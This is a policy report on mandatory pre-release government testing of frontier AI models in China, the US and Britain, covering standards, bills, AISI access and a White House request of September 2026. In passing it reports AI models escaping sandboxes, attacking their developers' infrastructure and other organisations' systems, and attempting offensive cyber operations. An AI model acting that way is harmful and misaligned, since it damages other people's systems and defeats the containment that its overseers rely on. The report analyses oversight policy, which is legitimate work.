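or 64 per cent. A censor might tolerate that for an unwelcome remark about history, especially with keyword filters to catch some of what gets through. It would be a poor safeguard against someone who needs the instructions for a weapon only once.

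A February 2024 technical document with the same title as the 2025 standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told companies to pay close attention to AI's long-term risks. The 2025 standard dropped that clause. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the standards to the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questions how far companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

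### Growing official interest in frontier risks

Chinese officials have paid more attention to these other risks since 2025, mostly outside the filing system. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that an official roadmap for future standards showed growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models. In October 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing pre-release assessment could be extended to severe threats of this kind.

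The strongest official warning so far is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026. TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee, and the Cyberspace Administration guided its work. The preface warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control. The framework also includes a system for managing the risks of AI agents. But it is guidance, and companies don't have to pass a test based on it before launching a model. TC260 could write such a test, since it also oversaw the 2025 standard, and it already knows about the risks.

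President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control of AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first known reference to that danger for AI specifically. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, cautions that the speech doesn't show that he shares Western researchers' worry about models pursuing their own aims. In late 2025, a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so some Chinese institutions are doing work closer to AISI's.

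That work could become part of the required assessment. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities were building a new safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, though the concerns it mentions are data leaks and false answers. Regulators still concentrate on information security and content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The moves of 2025 and 2026 have changed official discussion more than the requirements companies must meet.

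### Open weights and decisions left to companies

The Interim Measures regulate services, which leaves a large gap when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it outside China, where the filing has no force. The American framework under Executive Order 14409 also leaves out open models, but the gap matters more in China because so many of its leading models are open. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials were willing to accept the risks of letting developers publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations when AISI and CAISI tested it.

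Some Chinese developers have begun to delay or restrict releases voluntarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. In December 2026 MiniMax restricted some abilities of its new model, M4, and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the company had found M4 could escape from a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. DeepSeek had just published a policy that sets stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper with reason to present Chinese companies as responsible, but the decisions resemble Anthropic's with Claude Mythos Preview. Developers made the important decisions about cyber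 risk even though China requires assessment before public release.

The government may take more of these decisions itself. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that it may set different rules for open models depending on their risk. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not accessing one from abroad through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The controls would let officials stop an open release, but their main purpose is to keep valuable technology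 from rivals, so officials could block a model that is safe to publish because it is too valuable to share.

### How far the example carries

China's experience is good evidence that compulsory assessment need not halt AI development. Its companies have launched more than a thousand services under the system, and on AISI's individual cyber challenges the best open Chinese model was only about four months behind the American leaders. Nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the requirement. Some may launch abroad or sell to businesses while they wait for a filing.

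China has shown that a government can require testing before public release, but the tests it requires are cheap. A company can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot quickly, whereas simulated network attacks like AISI's need long, repeated runs and specialists to interpret them. A law requiring tests like AISI's for every frontier model would cost more per model than China's, but it would apply to far fewer models.

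Chinese officials can see a model before release and block it, but they tell the public little more than the names of services that passed. Pi and colleagues had to compile similar lists in the algorithm registry from Word documents because there was no searchable database. Despite their legal power over developers, officials have not published the kind of findings that AISI produces by agreement with developers.

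It is harder to learn from China whether a legal duty makes companies less open with testers. The Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Opponents of compulsory testing would predict this, but the law may not be the cause. Several people who spoke to the Asia Society argued that American limits on computing power left the laboratories with too little for safety tests. China also had no earlier period of voluntary testing to compare with the present one. As Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Chinese review belongs to a wider system that mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control. A company there has reasons to guard what it tells officials that a British or American developer would not have, and fewer ways to object publicly to unfair treatment.

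## American state laws and federal bills on testing

No American law requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model before release. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but leave the testing to the companies. Several federal proposals from 2026 would go further, though none had become law by the start of December.

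### What the three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois adds compulsory audits in 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows how similar the three laws are. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

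A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new model, covering its intended uses, the risk assessments, and any part outsiders played in those assessments. They can publish this report on the day of release, so state officials may first hear of a model when the public does.

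The laws differ more on incident reporting and penalties. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the other two states can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Only Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, but the state will not license the auditors, and a yearly audit could come months after a release. None of the three laws gives officials access to a model before its release or the power to block the release.

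According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law then holds them to their own commitments, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

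### California's first year

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the most detailed study of the law so far. They describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives officials some means of checking it. Legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later.

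New York and Illinois have copied much of the law, but its record is short. In November 2026 the Carnegie report was still advising California on basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also concluded that the state needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

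### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had persuaded her to act.

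According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would give CAISI a much larger role. It would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, at least six times its present funding. CAISI would license private assessors called independent verification organisations. Every large developer would have to hire one to check every six months whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Government testing of models would remain voluntary.

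In July the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require a licensed verifier only for "very large" developers, defined as those that over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A second group, with thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion, would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

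The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give verifiers stronger rights than METR or Apollo Research has under its agreements with developers. A verifier could see unredacted records and send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would publish a redacted copy, but a Commerce official could decide whether a disputed redaction was justified. The assessment would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

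The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", under a procedure described in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Before issuing a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

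Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline. On the public evidence, the bypass that Amazon found would also have fallen well short of the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the bill's own procedure. But that might not have stopped the June order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a different danger, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models.

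### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI proposed a compulsory government test in a blueprint published on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI would examine the models' capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model.

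Without a veto, the plan relies on publicity before a release and legal liability after any severe harm. Khan calls this the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks. A company could still release its model after a warning is published, and paying damages would not undo a biological attack.

The law would also give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She also notes that the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", the term that determines what the evaluation covers, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

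Even so, under OpenAI's plan a developer could no longer refuse a test, and the public would see the results, which CAISI rarely publishes today for American models. The government's inability to block a release would matter most if a developer read an alarming report and released the model anyway.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in June, when it proposed a regime like the one for aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse releases that fail their tests. The legislative text it later gave a few congressional offices was more cautious. Politico published the text on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the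 payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage would have 72 hours to report it.

To make the company stop, the Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model could harm the developer, its users and the public.

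Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

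Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had put its June proposals into legal language at policymakers' request and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He conceded that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. In December, chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

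Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft provide for a judge to review the Commerce Department's decisions, which Anthropic had good reason to want after June. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets officials suspend a model first and defend their decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would leave the model available until the department had won in court. The FRONTIER Act's approach is more sensible because the danger is by definition imminent.

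### The designs compared

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers | CAISI, plus private auditors | Registered private evaluators |
| Who pays | Developers | Developers | The government for CAISI, developers for auditors | Developers may pay |
| Deadline | Every six months | At least every six months | A period before release that Congress would set | Periodic assessments |
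| If the tester is late | Release need not wait | Release need not wait | Developer may release without penalty | Release apparently need not wait |
| Proof needed to stop a release | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop violations of the act | Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk and defends the finding if challenged | No test result can stop it | Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk to a court first |

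Of these four designs, only OpenAI's requires a government test before release. The Congressional Research Service lists another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment.

Private verifiers would spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists, but they would depend for income on the companies they assess. To limit this problem, the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry to get a licence. The Act would also protect them from most lawsuits if a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would be their main legal reason to be careful. Khan doubts that private verifiers are necessary. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner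 and with more independence.

### Deadlines and testing capacity

A compulsory test needs enough testers to finish it on time. If the law gave CAISI 30 days and a thorough test took one team 42 days, the team would miss every deadline by 12 days. Each developer would have to hand over its model, but under OpenAI's rule it could release the model on day 31 without waiting for the results.

CAISI could put two teams on each test. If the work divides evenly, they finish in 21 days and can complete 16 tests in 336 days, which fits into a year. But releases don't arrive at even intervals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners less than three weeks apart. If three developers submitted models on the same day, the work would come to

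3 × 42 = 126 team-days,

and CAISI would need at least five teams to finish within 30 days. An agency that hired enough people for an average month would miss its deadlines in a busy one. Some work doesn't divide at all, because an experiment that has to run for five weeks takes five weeks however many people supervise it.

CAISI could also shorten the test, but might then miss abilities that appear only with a large token budget, as they did in AISI's simulated network attack. Or it could ask for the model six weeks before release, but the developer might change the model in the meantime.

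Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In this example, two more weeks would be enough. If developers had to wait until testing finished, a breakdown at the testing body would stop every release. This is a realistic concern because AISI had to suspend its riskiest cyber evaluations for weeks in 2026. A fixed extension avoids both problems if the clock starts only when testers have working access. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by handing over its model slowly.

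More money would help, but Khan expects the main constraints to be expert staff, whom industry can pay far more, and secure computers for classified work. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on work, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office in charge of this. The bill creates the office's head, an Under Secretary for AI Security, in a single line among its definitions.

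### Overriding state law

Developers want one set of national rules, and all four federal designs would override at least some state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft is narrower. It would override only state laws that specifically regulate model development, and only for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but leave in place state laws on child safety and on how people use AI. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk.

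Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) argues that a single standard would protect the public without a patchwork of state regulations. So far the patchwork is modest, because the three state laws closely resemble each other. A company that can spend $10 billion on AI should be able to meet two different deadlines for reporting incidents. The argument for a single standard will be stronger if more states pass laws with conflicting requirements.

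Khan worries mainly about timing, because Congress can override state laws at once but a federal testing system would take years to build. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If SB 53 stopped applying on the day the bill passed, developers might well keep their frameworks online, but nobody could fine them for breaking their promises. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

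The bills also lose support because they would override state law. Republican Representative Chip Roy called this a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI thought the June draft was inadequate for the scale of the issue. But the White House is sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that parts of the industry opposed the draft and that many observers did not expect it to pass the House.

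Another common objection is that such rules protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Khan warns that audits and tests could impede a start-up about to enter the frontier group. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by setting high spending thresholds. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, praises the bill for leaving the technical standards to licensed verifiers, who can change their methods as models improve without waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

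### Constitutional risks of requiring approval

A law that let officials hold back a model could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are wary of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they publish. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might apply this doctrine to AI. They favour restricting dangerous models, which gives them reason to be optimistic about such a law's chances in court, but they take the objections seriously.

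The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case, a researcher challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts gave his source code some protection because researchers use such code to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which only give instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model.

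The government's legal burden would then depend on what its test measures. A rule that targets particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard few laws meet, while a content-neutral rule needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. Checking whether a model can take over a computer network looks like a test of conduct, but checking whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a test of content. Mark and Scher accept that those instructions would still be speech.

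Mark and Scher thought the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher were less sure that an argument about loss of control would succeed, because they thought some judges might find it too abstract. But they were writing in September 2025, and the government could now cite real incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

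By their account, an approval scheme that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to meeting all four requirements. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring the government to win in court before it can act. An approval rule with no deadline would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, which is another reason to prefer a fixed extension when testers run late.

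Mark and Scher also conclude that an agency could not create such a scheme by reading an old statute broadly, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions this important. They warn that even with a new law, the normal process for writing federal regulations may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, while Anthropic released Fable 5 only about two months after it announced Mythos Preview.

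## Britain's debate over a testing law

Labour won Britain's general election in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). AISI sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. Ministers have changed their reasons for keeping this access voluntary, and an American intervention in September 2026 gave both sides new evidence.

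### The bill that never came

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, outlined the plan in February 2024. Silicon UK quotes him promising to "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", under which developers would have had to hand over all their test data and explain what they were testing for. They would also have had to tell the government if they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests with independent oversight, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Like President Biden's 2023 order, the plan would mainly have required developers to share the results of their own tests with officials.

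Kyle became technology secretary after the election. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, planned to announce an AI bill in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, but the government dropped the bill from the speech at the last minute without giving a reason (GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*). The speech still included a general commitment to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Bird & Bird found no detail about those requirements in the speech or its background notes.

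Ministers then planned a bill that went further than Kyle's code. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing. This would have turned AISI's voluntary access into a legal right. The government first meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, then delayed it until at least the summer of 2025, and never introduced it.

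Ministers' stated reason was that Britain should regulate most AI at the point of use. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that Britain's existing expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer in April 2026. Under this approach, a financial regulator would look at how a bank uses AI, and a medicines regulator would look at how a hospital uses it.

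Regulating AI at the point of use is sensible for most systems, but Labour's promise concerned a handful of unusually powerful models. A financial regulator is not equipped to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before release, a model also has no point of use outside the company that built it.

Another reason for the bill's repeated delays, according to Computing, was fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, which cites three Labour sources for the new timetable, reports that ministers had become reluctant to risk discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, warned in March 2025 that the delay might reflect a wish to align with Washington (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow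 Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

None of this was an admission by a minister, but the timing fits the explanation, since the delay came as President Trump took office. The explanation became more convincing in December 2026, when a cabinet minister defended the lack of a law on similar grounds.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety without a new act of Parliament, but they have not used this power. It is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, so it would be an awkward basis for making OpenAI submit a model to tests of its hacking ability.

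### Narayan's condition for regulating

The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 3 August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. He said he cared about outcomes and did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". Andy Burnham, who had recently succeeded Starmer as prime minister, had just promoted Narayan to attend cabinet.

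This position was more open than the written answers, though Narayan did not say what would count as a failure of the voluntary system. The July incidents would have been a poor measure of failure, because a government test shortly before release would probably have come too late to stop them. Preventing such incidents requires rules on how companies contain and monitor the models they use internally.

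A month later, Onwurah sent him a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asking whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face, and whether existing rules on reporting such incidents were adequate.

She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had told MPs in 2023 that the companies could leave the Bletchley agreement at any time. Clifford had since advised the prime minister on AI and then taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. It was a different problem from AISI hiring engineers from the laboratories, because a lobbyist's job is to influence the people who would write the law.

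The government responded to the incidents by announcing a team, which Computer Weekly compared to first responders, to deal with attacks by AI agents. The team may limit the damage once an agent has escaped, but it doesn't let officials see the model any earlier.

### The American request for first access

On Thursday 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

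A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with June, when AISI and the American government both tested Claude Fable 5 before its release. The Americans may have tested it first, but if they did not, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

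Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. It did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

It is less clear which other models AISI missed. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the Politico story to mean that AISI would not get these models either, and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had failed to submit a model. Neither company confirmed that AISI would not get them. AISI could still test publicly available models as a customer, but it could not do this with Mythos 5.1 because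 Anthropic was not selling that model to anyone in Britain.

The British government said little in public. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations two days before the story broke, but it is not known whether they discussed the request.

The more important reply was Narayan's private lobbying. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after this lobbying, and that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Representatives of Trump and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*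 (2026). AISI has certainly continued to test OpenAI's products, and by early December it had found that two of them could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

The White House withdrew its objection 17 days after the story broke, which is quick for a dispute between governments and suggests that AISI's good relations with Washington have some value. But it did not promise to consult Britain before raising another objection, and the developers took on no new obligation to share anything.

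The episode also showed that a foreign government could obstruct Britain's access to models, a weakness that hardly featured in the 2024 dispute. Critics had worried then that developers would refuse to show Britain their models, but by 2026 the leading developers had been sharing models with AISI for almost two years.

### What a statute could have changed in September

If Parliament had passed Labour's bill in 2025, it might have required developers to give AISI each new frontier model before offering it in Britain. Even then, Anthropic could have legally withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, because it was offering the model only to American organisations.

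The law would have mattered more for a model on general sale. If the White House had asked Anthropic to keep Opus 5.5 from AISI, the company would have had to postpone the British launch, break British law by launching anyway, or refuse the request.

Defying the White House's September request would have been risky. The request had no obvious legal force, but the Commerce Department could have followed it with an export control letter like the one it sent in June. Anthropic could then have faced American penalties for giving the model to AISI without a licence. Most companies in that position would postpone the British launch, and British businesses would have to wait for a model that their competitors abroad were already using.

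That possibility also gives Britain leverage. A company that is losing British sales has a reason to lobby the White House, and American officials who want American products to dominate the market have a reason to listen. Britain had to rely on Narayan's persuasion in September, and a law would have given the companies a financial reason to support that effort.

It is hard to know how much that would have been worth. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that developers will put up with a lot to keep a large market. But the EU doesn't make them wait for a government test, and Britain is a smaller market. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) points out that British organisations get most of their advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services from abroad. A postponed launch would therefore affect many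 industries at once.

Google DeepMind is a partial exception. It belongs to an American company, Alphabet, but has its headquarters in London, where British law applies directly to its offices and staff.

A law might also protect the time AISI has for its tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the American government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If AISI had to start at the same time as those partners, it would have only the time left before the public release, which OpenAI promised would be a matter of days for GPT-6 Astra. A legal minimum of, say, three weeks would force developers either to let both governments test at once, which would still require American consent, or to launch later in Britain.

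A British statute would therefore have helped more in 2024 than in September 2026. When Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it, no American official was blocking testing, so a legal duty might well have been enough to get the model tested.

### What the human rights committee wants

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published its report on 14 September, ten days before the American request became public. It had been working on the subject since July 2025 and held ten evidence sessions.

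Most of the examples in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concern everyday uses of AI. They include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good cause, and facial recognition in public places.

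The committee's main complaint is that British law makes the wrong people responsible. Existing rules apply mostly when somebody deploys a system, so responsibility falls on the employer or public body that bought it, which may have little idea how it works. The large developers could fix a problem at its source, but they are free to pass liability on to their customers. This is a good argument against the government's point-of-use approach, because a local council can decide not to use a biased system but can't retrain the model.

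The committee wants an AI bill that would place duties on everyone in the supply chain, with heavier duties where the risk is greater. The bill would ban some uses, after a public consultation on which ones. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish companies that broke the rules. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee notes that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block the release of dangerous ones, and that AISI has no statutory power.

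Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. This form of licensing goes further than anything Labour promised in 2024, but the requirement might still miss some of the models AISI worries about most. Software for profiling prisoners would very likely need approval, but a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills might not, unless the bill defined risks to human rights broadly enough to include cyberattacks.

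### What the business committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons concentrates on frontier models. In a letter of 7 September, the committee, then still called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to de Zoete that it had asked AISI in July for a meeting and got no confirmation for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away. A delay like this weakens the argument that government testers are publicly accountable.

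AISI did appear on 13 October, along with senior officials. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee's chair, Labour MP Liam Byrne, said afterwards that companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

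The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, then lists ten gaps in the British system and makes recommendations on each. Five of the ten directly concern testing before release.

- **Access.** The government has no statutory power to obtain a model, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see one before release.
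- **Verification.** Nobody independent has to check what developers claim about the safety of their models.
- **Evidence.** Developers do not have to produce proof of safety before they release a model.
- **Power to halt.** No public body can restrict or stop a deployment, even when its own assessment of the danger differs from the company's.
- **Irreversible release.** Safeguards are too weak for releases that a developer cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

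The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, including enforceable containment. That would address incidents like those in July. Compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers are also missing.

The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. At present, each developer decides that for itself when it releases a model. Officials could not fairly use a power to halt until someone had defined an acceptable risk, which may be why the committee lists the missing definition first.

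The committee does not want AISI to become an enforcer by accident. It stresses that AISI is not a regulator and that its voluntary cooperation and access to talent need protecting. The power to halt would fit best with a separate regulator, since AISI could then keep working with developers much as it does now.

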